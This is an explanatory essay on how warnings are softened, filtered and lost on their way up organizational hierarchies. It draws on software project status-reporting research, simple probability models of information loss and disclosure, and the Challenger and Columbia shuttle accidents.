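Researchers have studied softened reports most closely in software projects, partly because it is hard to see how far along software is. Unlike a half-built bridge, a half-built payroll system may look finished on a screen. Executives therefore depend on project managers, who often report a project's status as a color. A green project needs no special attention, an amber or yellow one needs some, and a red one needs help from senior executives.

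*The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014), an article for executives by Keil, Smith and two colleagues, begins with HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website. Outside consultants warned of many of its problems in March 2013, yet lawmakers complained that Congress had been told as late as September that the project was on track. The site opened on October 1 and worked so badly that it seemed to endanger health care reform itself.

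A project status report can be wrong because the manager has misjudged the project, or because she has deliberately misreported it. The second kind of error is bias. Research that includes *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) suggests that managers of high-risk projects bias 60% of their reports, and that the bias is twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. Out of 100 reports, about 40 would make the project look better than the manager believes it to be, and 20 would make it look worse. A manager might exaggerate a problem to get a bigger budget, or to look impressive when she solves it.

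These figures are less solid than they sound. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* presents them as findings from a review of 56 experienced project managers' records. In a more technical paper, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*, Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014) trace them to a simulation model that drew on the opinions of those 56 managers and a few risk experts. They add that nobody knows exactly how often project managers misreport. The 60% is an informed estimate for risky projects, and there is no good reason to apply it to every status report in a company.

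In a 2009 study, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers about selective reporting, which means making a project look better or worse than the manager thinks it is. Reports with more optimistic bias tended to be of lower quality, and projects with lower-quality reports tended to have worse results, though managers may also write misleading reports because their projects are failing. How selectively managers reported depended on the executive's power over them, their trust in the executive and how well the executive communicated.

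Bad news is particularly hard to report when a senior executive has championed the project. One interviewee in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* said that telling such an executive to cancel it would probably be "career suicide, to be honest." Ambition also mattered, as it had in Read's study half a century earlier. In a survey of about 250 people working on state government projects, those with higher career aspirations were more likely to misreport. Another study found that employees were less willing to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault or believed they still had time to fix it.

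Keil and colleagues studied how misreporting happens on real projects by interviewing 95 people connected with nine computer projects in one American state. A state board monitored all nine and could cut off their funding. When the study began, the board rated eight of them green and one yellow. The researchers found misreporting on eight of the nine, including at least seven of the eight that started out green.

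Few of the tactics required an outright lie. On one project, staff answered only the questions the board's auditors asked, and called this "self-censoring." On another, managers met deadlines by removing features from each release without saying so. A third team did report unfinished work as complete, and moved other unfinished work into a "phase 2" and "phase 3" that the auditors would not examine. On a fourth project, managers reported delays without explaining them. By the time the state had received a tenth of that system, it had spent half the budget for outside suppliers.

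More auditing did not reliably help. Keil and colleagues saw a full cycle of distrust in five of the nine cases. Staff felt the auditors were treating them unfairly and became more guarded. The auditors took this for deceit or incompetence and asked even more questions. On the one project without misreporting, the staff and auditors had spent time agreeing on what the reports should contain.

### From red to green

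A single manager can change a project's reported status from red to green without inventing anything. Suppose Tomas is managing a bus company's new payroll system, which is due to start on March 1. On January 10, testers discover that the system miscalculates overtime for all 900 drivers, and nobody knows why. His monthly report is due in a week, and he drafts it three times.

| Draft | Status | Wording |
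|---|---|---|
| Monday | Red | "The system miscalculates overtime for all 900 drivers. We have no fix. We cannot start on March 1." |
| Wednesday | Amber | "Overtime calculations need further work. The team is investigating. The March 1 start is at risk." |
| Friday | Green | "Core payroll is complete. Driver overtime will follow in phase 2. On track for March 1." |

By Wednesday, Tomas has remembered that he still has almost seven weeks. He cuts the mention of 900 drivers because it makes the problem look large, and the admission that he has no fix because it makes him look helpless. The amber draft is vague, but the words "at risk" would still give the finance director a reason to call him.

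On Friday he thinks about that telephone call. The director chose this system herself and has praised it to the board. If he counts overtime as a separate phase, the core payroll is complete, the project is on track, and he can defend every sentence in the report. But the company won't be able to pay its drivers correctly with the new system on March 1. The director reads the green report and gives notice on the old payroll software, which will stop working at the end of February.

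## What each layer removes, and what a leader can infer from silence

The finance director who read Tomas's green report relied on him because she had no time to test the payroll system herself. Time gets scarcer towards the top of a company. If each of 10,000 employees sent the chief executive one page a week, and she spent two minutes on each, she would need 333 hours to read them all, but a week has only 168. One of the economist Anthony Downs's starting assumptions in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964) was that decision makers can absorb only so much data and consider only so many issues at once.

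Managers also have to filter because many alarms are false. Suppose staff raise 500 concerns a month, of which five are serious. A manager recognizes nine in ten of the serious ones but mistakes one in ten of the harmless ones for serious, so on average he passes on 4.5 serious concerns and 49.5 harmless ones. If a second manager judges these independently and just as accurately, about four serious and five harmless concerns reach the next level. The two layers cut 500 concerns to about nine and lose about one serious concern a month. A chief executive who insisted on seeing everything would have to find the five serious concerns among the 500 herself.

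An economist writing for Econlib describes the trade-off similarly, saying that a large organization gathers far more information than one person could but transmits it less reliably. At the extreme, according to Mises Wire, a president receives a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of intelligence staff. The economist Gordon Tullock objected that condensing information this way works only if each official has a reason to pass on the truth, whereas promotion depends largely on pleasing superiors. The two managers above sorted concerns by seriousness. A manager who sorts them by how they will make him look also passes on fewer, but he will leave out serious ones that reflect badly on him.

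### How losses multiply

Messages deteriorate even when nobody has anything to hide. In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people retell a text in a chain, each working from the previous person's version. Names and numbers seldom survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions turned into their opposites, yet participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. In one series of drawings, an owl became a recognizable cat after 18 successive copies. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that companies rely on the same kind of copying, and that the accumulated losses limit how large a firm can usefully grow.

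The basic arithmetic is short. If each of *n* layers passes on a share *s* of what it receives, the share that reaches the top is

*s* × *s* × … × *s* = *sⁿ*

If each of six layers passes on half of what it receives, 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%, reaches the top. The chief executive then learns about 16 of every 1,000 facts known on the shop floor. Tullock, in a 1965 passage that Econlib quotes, called this "whispering down the lane" and wrote that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Strictly, the surviving share shrinks exponentially, but the loss can't grow that way because it can't exceed 100%. According to the Nautilus Institute, Downs similarly argued in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that when many officials each condense a report a little, the final version differs greatly from the original.

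Williamson applied the arithmetic to control, meaning the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) illustrates this with orders going down. If 90% of orders reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker intact, 85.5% get through (0.90 × 0.95). Williamson's exponent is *n* − 1 because he counted the workers as a level, and three levels have only two steps between them.

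Removing layers can also block bad news, because each remaining manager has more people to listen to. News from a hundred workers takes two steps to reach the top if every manager has ten subordinates, and three if every manager has five. If managers with ten subordinates pass on 80% of bad news and those with five pass on 90%, then 64% (0.8²) reaches the top of the flatter company and 73% (0.9³) reaches the top of the taller one. But if managers with five subordinates pass on only 85%, the taller company's share falls to 61%, slightly below the flatter company's.

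We have assumed so far that good and bad news are equally likely to get through, which would leave the leader poorly informed but not misled. Now suppose each layer passes on 95% of good news but only 70% of warnings, for reasons such as ambition and fear of upsetting the boss. After five layers, 77% of the good news (0.95⁵) reaches the chief executive, but only 17% of the warnings (0.70⁵). If the shop floor sent equal numbers of each, the chief executive sees nearly five pieces of good news for every warning. Yet each manager passed on most of the warnings he received and could sincerely claim to be open to bad news.

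These shares are illustrative, and the calculation treats all warnings as equally easy to pass on. Suppose instead that half are blunt, with a 95% chance of surviving each layer, and half are faint, like Ines's email about "some variation in cut-off behaviour", with a 45% chance. The first layer still passes on 70% of warnings, but 40% now reach the top rather than 17%, because most of those that survive the first layer are blunt. Less than 2% of the faint ones arrive. The simple formula can therefore overstate how many warnings a leader misses, and it doesn't show that most of the ones she misses are faint.

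Researchers disagree about whether managers can restore what earlier layers lost. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors need not compound in this way, and that a firm with effective monitoring could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. They are right about a manager who has only the copy. But a manager who reads "minor open items" can go to the laboratory and ask Ines what they are, and he may then send up a better report than the one he received. The formula therefore fits best where managers don't check the reports they receive.

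Downs wrote that this distortion may give officials at the top of a hierarchy with many levels an overly optimistic picture that reflects their own preconceptions and wishes. Another economist, Kenneth Boulding, said in 1966 that the leaders of large, authoritarian organizations were especially likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds." Neither man measured this. Downs was also writing mainly about organizations whose output is not sold on a market. He excluded General Motors as a whole, but not a part of it such as Chevrolet's public relations department. The Econlib writer thinks private firms lose information in the same way, but that financial losses push them to correct their mistakes. That correction may come too late if the lost information was a safety warning.

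### A second route to the top

Downs wrote that people at the top need extra channels and ways around the middle levels to check how much the official channel distorts information, even though these routes look inefficient. One example is a skip-level channel, which takes information to a senior leader without going through the sender's own manager.

Suppose such a route delivers 30% of warnings, independently of the five-layer chain, which delivers 17%. The leader misses a warning only if both routes fail, which happens 58% of the time (0.83 × 0.70). Her chance of hearing it rises from 17% to 42%, even though the new route misses most warnings.

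Much of the gain depends on the hotline being independent of the management chain. If the director who edits the monthly reports also decides which hotline complaints reach the leader, the hotline may deliver only warnings that the chain would have delivered anyway. The leader's chance of hearing a warning then stays at 17%, though she may feel better informed because she hears the same warning twice.

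Fear can also make both routes fail together, since each depends on someone at the bottom speaking up. Suppose that in half of all cases everyone is too frightened to use either route, and that in the other half each route works twice as well, delivering 34% and 60% of warnings. Each route's average is unchanged, but together they deliver 37% of warnings instead of 42%.

### Conclusions without their evidence

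A message can reach the top without the evidence a leader needs to judge it. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). Someone draws a conclusion from a body of evidence and passes on only the conclusion. Anyone who read "minor open items" got the opinion of Ines's manager, but couldn't tell that it was based on three stuck switches out of forty, with no known cause.

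This is partly due to the same need to save time that makes filtering necessary. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied the extreme case, a model in which people pass on only approval or disapproval. They noted that a fuller account would have to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of richer messages, which take time to send.

The lost uncertainty matters most when a leader combines several reports. Suppose five departments must all be ready before a product can go on sale in June. Each manager thinks his department has an 80% chance of being ready and writes, "We expect to be ready in June." The chief executive reads all five reports and expects a June launch. If the departments' delays are unrelated, the chance that all five will be ready is 0.8⁵, or 33%. No manager misreported anything, but the chief executive could have calculated this herself if they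 had sent her the percentages.

Experts face a similar problem when they explain their work to other people. The Econlib writer, who teaches in Louisiana, described a Massachusetts blizzard to students as a "hurricane with snow." The phrase conveyed how serious the storm was, but a student who took it literally could conclude that a blizzard is a kind of tropical storm. Students can ask what the phrase means, but a vice president two levels above the expert has to send the question back down the chain. That is harder, so some misunderstandings go uncorrected.

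### Why silence does not give bad news away

A leader who suspects that managers are withholding bad news might try to infer it from their silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this kind of inference should work almost perfectly. They were thinking of cases such as sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to managers.

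Suppose five project managers each have a different certified test score, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (excellent). They can show their score or keep quiet, but they can't forge it. If all five kept quiet, the leader would assume each had the average score, 3, so the managers with 4 and 5 show theirs. The average among the silent managers is now 2, so the manager with 3 speaks up too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the manager with 2 does the same. This process, which economists call unraveling, leaves only the manager with 1 silent, so everyone can infer his score.

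The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if the leader can't tell whether a silent manager knows anything. The example changes if there are five more managers who haven't yet had a test, and whose projects would also average 3. If the managers with results of 1 and 2 stay silent too, the seven silent projects average 18 ÷ 7, or about 2.6. The leader has no reason to rate a silent project below 2.6, so both managers look better by staying silent than by showing their results, and the unraveling stops at 3.

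Ignorance is a believable excuse in most companies. Nobody had asked Ines to run heaters over a weekend, so nobody noticed that the results were missing. If the company had required a weekend test, someone would have asked about an empty line on the form. The argument also depends on proof, and a status color proves very little. Tomas could write "green" for his payroll system and defend it, so he did not have to stay silent.

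Even where the excuse isn't available, people may not draw the right conclusion. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument with a simple game in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what they weren't shown, unless they received repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to those predictions.

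The players weren't managers, and real leaders know something about the people who report to them. But the condition about feedback is a problem for executives, because a player can learn the answer at the end of every round, while an executive who trusted a quiet department may not find out for three years that she was wrong. By then, half the people involved may have left.

### How much reassurance silence gives

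How far a leader should trust silence depends on how often people report real problems. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 projects (10%) have a serious problem, people report 30% of those problems to the leader, and nobody reports a problem that doesn't exist. That leaves 970 projects with no report, and 70 of them have a serious problem. Hearing nothing about a project therefore lowers its estimated risk only from 10% to 7.2% (70 ÷ 970).

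If she heard about 95% of problems, only five of 905 silent projects would have one, a risk of 0.6%. In general, with a prior risk *r* and a reporting rate *d*, Bayes' rule gives

risk after silence = *r*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*r*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *r*)]

The same silence can therefore mean very different things in two companies. A leader who thinks her staff report 95% of problems when they report only 30% will underestimate the risk of a project with no reported problems by a factor of 13.

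The reporting rate has to account for warnings lost on the way up. Even if every employee spoke up, the five-layer chain would deliver only 17% of warnings, so a leader who heard nothing could lower a 10% estimate of the risk only to 8.5%. With the independent second route, a leader who still heard nothing could lower it to 6.1%.

A long silence is more reassuring than a short one only if each month brings a fresh chance of hearing something. If a problem had a new and independent 30% chance of reaching the leader every month, a year without news would reduce the risk of a hidden problem from 10% to less than 0.2%. But if the one person who knows is afraid of her director in January, she is probably still afraid in December, and eleven more quiet months leave the risk close to 7.2%. A leader can roughly estimate the reporting rate by counting how many of the problems that eventually came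 out had reached her beforehand, though she will miss the ones that never came out.

### What it costs to reward a warning

After a run of flops, the film producer Samuel Goldwyn supposedly told his staff to say exactly what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job." Levitt and Snyder (1997) open *Is no news bad news?* with this line, then work out what a leader would have to offer instead.

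In their model, a manager first decides how hard to work on a project, and the owner can't see his effort. He then learns privately how likely the project is to succeed and decides what to tell her. She can base his pay on what he says and on how the project turns out.

A leader doesn't have to pay an employee extra for honest news about his project if she uses it only in ways that don't affect the project, such as licensing another company's technology as a backup. The project still runs to its end, so its success or failure is still evidence of how hard he worked. She can pay him based on the result, regardless of what he told her beforehand, so he loses nothing by being frank.

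Cancelling the project is different, because nobody will know how it would have ended. A manager who would get nothing for a cancelled project will keep quiet and hope it succeeds. To get a warning, the owner has to pay him more for a cancelled project than for a failed one, though less than for a successful one. But that payment also reduces the penalty for doing the job badly.

An invented example that fits the model shows how expensive this can be. A project earns $3 million if it succeeds and loses $3 million if it fails. With ordinary effort, its chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Hard work is like drawing two such chances and keeping the better one, which raises the average from one-half to two-thirds. The manager values the evenings and weekends this takes at $50,000. If the owner never cancels projects, she has to offer him a $300,000 bonus for success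 to make hard work worth his while, because hard work adds one-sixth to his chance of getting the bonus, and a sixth of $300,000 is $50,000.

Now suppose she cancels whenever the chance of success is below 50%, the point at which the project starts to lose money on average. A manager whose project has exactly a 50% chance must expect to earn as much by admitting it as by staying silent, so a warning has to pay half the success bonus. With that half guaranteed, hard work raises his expected share of the bonus only from 62.5% to 70.8%, a gain of one-twelfth of the bonus. To keep hard work worthwhile, the success bonus must double to $600,000, and a warning then earns $300,000. Cancelling bad projects improves the average result by $250,000 before bonuses, but the bonuses cost $225,000 more.

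She would earn more with a less strict policy. If she cancels only below a 36% chance of success, the bonuses fall to about $426,000 for a success and $153,000 for a warning. After paying them she keeps $912,000 on average, compared with $825,000 under the strict policy and $800,000 if she never cancels. But this means she must let a project with a 40% chance continue, even though such projects lose $600,000 on average. Levitt and Snyder prove that, in general, an owner who wants both early warnings and hard work should commit to continuing some projects that she expects to lose money.

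That promise is hard to keep once she has heard the bad news. If she can't commit to it, she will cancel every project below the break-even point, and Levitt and Snyder find that she is sometimes better off not asking for warnings at all. They suggest she could make interference less likely by moving a team off site with its own budget or by being too busy to step in. Both would also tend to make it harder for the next piece of bad news to reach her.

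Levitt and Snyder had only anecdotes to compare with the theory, and their police examples fit together awkwardly. They suggest that police departments do little to bring bad news upward partly because chiefs and mayors may gain little from hearing it. Yet their introduction cites the police beating of Rodney King, which eventually led to riots in Los Angeles, as a case where an early warning could have helped officials calm the public. The model also leaves out fear of humiliation and concern for other people, so a company can't use it to decide how large a bonus to pay.

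It helps to identify people a leader can reward for bad news without also rewarding bad work. Levitt and Snyder point to independent auditors and outside consultants, who can report problems freely because they didn't cause them. A consultant who stays on to reorganize the company loses that advantage, and so does an auditor who discovers he missed a fraud last year. Ines did not design the safety switch, so rewarding her for reporting it would not reward bad work of her own. Her warning still has to pass through the engineers and managers whose work it calls into question.

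## Warnings reclassified as acceptable risk: Challenger and Columbia

Engineers first warned in 1977 that the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets might leak burning gas. On January 28, 1986, one leaked, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. In the years between, managers received memos, test results and reports of burned parts. They reviewed the problem repeatedly and kept recording it as an acceptable risk.

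### How burned seals became normal

Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, built the boosters in segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed Thiokol's work. Two rubber O-rings, each a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every joint between segments, with the second ring as a backup. Putty was supposed to protect both rings, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch them.

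A 1977 test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure instead of closing, which left the rings less to press against. Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found two further memos from 1978 and 1979 but no reply to either. In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that the backup ring might not work. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters granted a waiver. Many of the people involved still believed the backup ring would seal in all but rare cases.

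Meanwhile, the boosters were coming back from flights with damaged rings:

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What managers recorded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inch into a ring | Nothing at the next top-level review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas had burned rings in more than one joint | Acceptable, because a ring could lose more and still seal |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas had blown past rings after the coldest launch so far | Acceptable risk |
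| 51-B, April 1985 | One ring had never sealed, and its backup had burned too | A formal constraint on launching, which the booster manager waived for every later flight |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Gas had burned two rings and blown past one of them | "No 61-B Flight Anomalies" |

After shuttle flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inch from an O-ring. In a laboratory test, a ring that had lost 0.095 inch still sealed. NASA therefore kept flying with a margin of about 5%, although the original design had allowed for no burning.

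NASA reviewed each flight at four levels, from IV up to I. Thiokol certified its hardware at Level IV, Marshall's project managers reviewed it at Level III, the shuttle program manager in Houston at Level II, and headquarters gave final approval at Level I. After 51-C, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made a leak more likely, and Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, took an 18-page analysis to an intermediate review. Each level has to shorten what it receives, but by Level I managers had reduced the analysis to a one-page chart that left out temperature, the finding that would matter most for Challenger a year later. The chart listed the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy," meaning the backup ring that NASA had officially stopped counting on two years earlier.

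On flight 51-B, gas removed 0.171 inch from a ring in the nozzle joint, nearly twice the maximum Thiokol's model had predicted. Engineers blamed the leak check, in which they forced gas between the rings before launch, and decided to raise the pressure. But higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As engineers raised the pressure in stages, the share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

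By late 1985, burned rings were so familiar that Marshall no longer counted them as anomalies, so its anomaly-tracking system did not pick them up. Each burned ring also widened the range of past experience that managers used to judge the next one. On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem "closed" in another tracking system. Thiokol had requested the closure while its engineers were still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked the engineer who drafted the request why he had done so, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy later said that marking the problem closed was an error.

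Some of Thiokol's engineers were much more worried than these records suggest. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president in writing that a failed joint could cause "loss of human life." In October, Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!" He also thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters. When a commissioner asked him at a hearing after the accident whether he had voiced that concern, Ebeling said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

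### The evening before the launch

On January 27, forecasters predicted that the temperature at the launch site in Florida would fall to 18 degrees Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to spring into the gap as the joint opened. Boisjoly compared the stiff rubber to a brick being pushed into a crack instead of a sponge. In a conference call with Marshall at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. In a second call at 8:45 p.m., its vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, presented a written recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53 degrees, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight.

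Marshall's managers challenged this. Gas had also blown past rings on a flight at 75 degrees, so they doubted that cold was the cause. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that the cold was "away from goodness." George Hardy, the senior Marshall engineer on the call, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it.

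The data for a stronger argument existed. Thiokol and NASA compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75 degrees and showed no pattern. According to the Commission, rings in the joints between segments had suffered damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 or above. If damage had struck seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that it would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. Because the engineers were asking only about temperature that evening, this result is stronger evidence than if someone had found it by searching through dozens of possible causes.

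Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line to reconsider and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from earlier flights. They stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other vice presidents decided to recommend the launch.

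Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol could not. This reversal of the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because requiring proof of danger then allows a launch that requiring proof of safety would prevent. Marshall's managers denied reversing anything and said they had questioned the data as they would at any review.

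When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle manager, asked whether anyone disagreed. Nobody spoke. About half an hour later, he and Mulloy telephoned the Level II manager, Arnold Aldrich, to discuss ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the rings were a Level III matter, and that Level III had resolved it. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the O-ring issue, but he was not in the launch decision chain and did not pass it on.

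The head of spaceflight at headquarters, the director of the launch center, the launch director and Aldrich all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would have stopped the launch. This is easy to say after an accident, but Aldrich had no chance at 11:30 that evening to show what he would have done.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He wrote in an appendix to the Commission's report that working engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

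NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or 1 in 68. If the true risk had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Managers had taken comfort from 24 successful flights, but that record was little help in telling which of the two estimates was right. A run of 24 successes is almost certain if the risk of failure is 1 in 100,000, and still has a 79% chance if the risk is 1 in 100. Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which a player survives one turn and concludes that the next is less dangerous.

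### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules. She had begun her study expecting to find that they knowingly broke the rules under pressure to launch, and she considered what she found more disturbing. She used the term "normalization of deviance" to describe how people gradually came to accept repeated departures from expected performance as normal risk.

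Vaughan found the same five steps repeatedly in the history of the O-rings. Engineers saw a sign of danger, such as a burned ring. They formally acknowledged that the risk might be higher than they had thought. They then analyzed the damage and ran tests. They and their managers formally accepted the risk based on that work. Finally, the shuttle flew and returned, which seemed to confirm their decision. When the next ring burned, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted.

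Each step seemed reasonable to the people taking it, partly because the signs of danger were hard to read at the time. Some were mixed, since a flight with no ring damage might follow one with damage. Some were weak. Thiokol noted that the cold launch of 51-C had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, so a repeat seemed unlikely. Others became routine because they occurred so often. In an interview two years after the accident, Mulloy said that if there was a fatal error, it was accepting the 51-B damage, and that something was "drastically wrong" when engineers concluded that damage they had never expected was okay.

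The payroll manager Tomas knew in January that his system did not work, but he softened his reports. People who have normalized a problem, by contrast, can mislead even when they report honestly, because they no longer think they have bad news.

### Structural secrecy

Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why people outside the group did not correct it. She used the term for the way the ordinary organization of work, including specialties, levels of hierarchy and reporting rules, keeps people from knowing things even when nobody wants to hide them.

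Marshall's engineers knew more about liquid-fuel engines than about solid-fuel boosters, and Lucas said they relied heavily on Thiokol's expertise. The reviews then reduced what the specialists knew to a few charts, which officials at headquarters had little means to question. Reporting narrowed further in 1983, when the Level II office stopped requiring reports on problems with hardware that was Marshall's sole responsibility. The most critical items were still supposed to be reported, but Aldrich never heard of the launch constraint.

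On the evening of January 27, structural secrecy also kept information from people on the same call. The participants were in Utah, Alabama and Florida, connected only by telephone. Nobody at Marshall heard the discussion at Thiokol, so they did not know that its engineers still objected. In Alabama, Marshall engineer Ben Powers told his boss that he agreed with Thiokol that it was too cold to launch. Hardy, who was at the same site, said during the evening, "for God's sake, don't let me make a dumb mistake," but Powers's boss did not tell him what Powers thought.

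### Disagreement about who was to blame

The Commission blamed poor communication and management. It concluded that Marshall tended to "contain potentially serious problems" instead of reporting them upward, and that Thiokol had changed its recommendation to please a major customer. Thiokol had reason to please NASA, which was preparing to let competitors bid for part of the booster work.

*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's history of the Marshall center, argues that this account was too simple. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol believed that the joints were safe, so they could not have predicted the accident, and they kept silent because they were confident, not because they planned to cover up problems. They had also briefed headquarters officials in detail in August 1985 on burned rings, including the doubts about the backup. Even the Commission thought the briefing contained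 enough to require repairs before the next flight.

But the chapter also reports that Marshall evidently had Thiokol remove from that briefing a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Marshall's managers disputed the effect of cold, so they may have thought the sentence was wrong. But without it, nobody at headquarters could disagree with them. Leaders need to hear about disputed dangers as well as agreed ones, and managers who report only what they believe will leave the disputed ones out.

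Engineers also disagreed about how free they had been to speak. Ray said he could pick up the telephone and talk to anybody at Marshall, but Powers said nobody there overrode the chain of command.

Vaughan agrees with the Marshall history that the managers were sincere, and she adds an explanation of how they became so confident. Her account seems stronger for the years of burned O-rings than for the evening before the launch. Nobody had yet normalized launching at 29 degrees, the temperature expected by the engineers, who objected because it was outside all experience. Vaughan argues that managers applied their usual standards to this unusual case. They wanted numbers, which Boisjoly did not have, and a signed recommendation from the contractor, which Thiokol sent.

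The explanations also lead to different remedies. If a few managers withheld bad news, NASA could replace them and tell their successors to report more. If the organization produced the managers' confidence, new managers would eventually make a similar mistake. Different managers were in charge when Columbia launched seventeen years later.

### Columbia and the foam

Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003. After 81.7 seconds, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. In its *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the foam had broken through the protective layer on the wing's front edge. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, hot air came in through the hole and melted the wing's aluminum structure. The shuttle broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land, killing its crew of seven.

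NASA's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris. But foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures, and technicians had grown used to repairing the dents. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster on another flight. Managers ordered a study but did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, and they let Columbia launch before it was finished.

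The day after Columbia's launch, NASA staff examining film of it saw the foam strike, but they couldn't tell exactly where the foam had hit or what it had damaged. Images from military satellites or telescopes might have shown them. During the flight, three people asked NASA managers for such images, in this order: the head of the group that analyzed launch film, a manager at a contractor, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage.

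Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who needed the images. The colleagues she asked did not know about Rocha's request, which had gone to a manager in the engineering office. When she found no official requirement for the images, she stopped the effort to get them.

The Board also listed eight "missed opportunities" to learn about the damage. Rocha asked whether the crew had inspected the wing and got no answer. Mission Control did not ask an astronaut to send down a video he had taken of the fuel tank. NASA staff discussed images with the government's mapping agency but did not pursue them. A military officer started looking for suitable equipment but stopped on Ham's order. A safety manager from headquarters raised the matter with two other safety officials, neither of whom acted. A flight director made inquiries and reported that the answer was no. Near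 the end of the mission, a senior official agreed to accept images only if taking them would not interfere with other work, and none arrived.

Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal to seek images wrong and "bordering on irresponsible." In it, he brought up the NASA posters that told staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague, but he didn't send it. He later said he did not want to jump the chain of command. Staying within it is one of the unwritten rules that Detert and Edmondson identified.

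Columbia's engineers had to show that something was unsafe, as Challenger's had on the eve of its launch. This time, managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for images, and the engineers needed the images to get that evidence.

### The slide

On January 24, engineers from Boeing, a NASA contractor, presented their analysis of the foam strike. One slide was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration." The title meant that their method tended to overestimate damage to the shuttle's protective tiles, which sounded like good news.

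The main reason for doubt was at the bottom of the slide, in smaller type. The engineers had based their method on tests with foam pieces of about 3 cubic inches, but they estimated that the piece that hit Columbia was 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times as large. The slide described this as "significantly outside of test database." Edward Tufte, an expert on information display who analyzed the slide for the Board, noted that it used forms of the word "significant" five times, with several meanings. A clearer title would have been "The foam was 640 times larger than anything in our tests, so we cannot say whether the shuttle is safe."

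A manager who had attended the presentation then summarized it aloud for Ham's team, shortening the analysis again and leaving out most of the remaining doubt. The Board thought a senior manager could easily read the slide and "not realize that it addresses a life-threatening situation."

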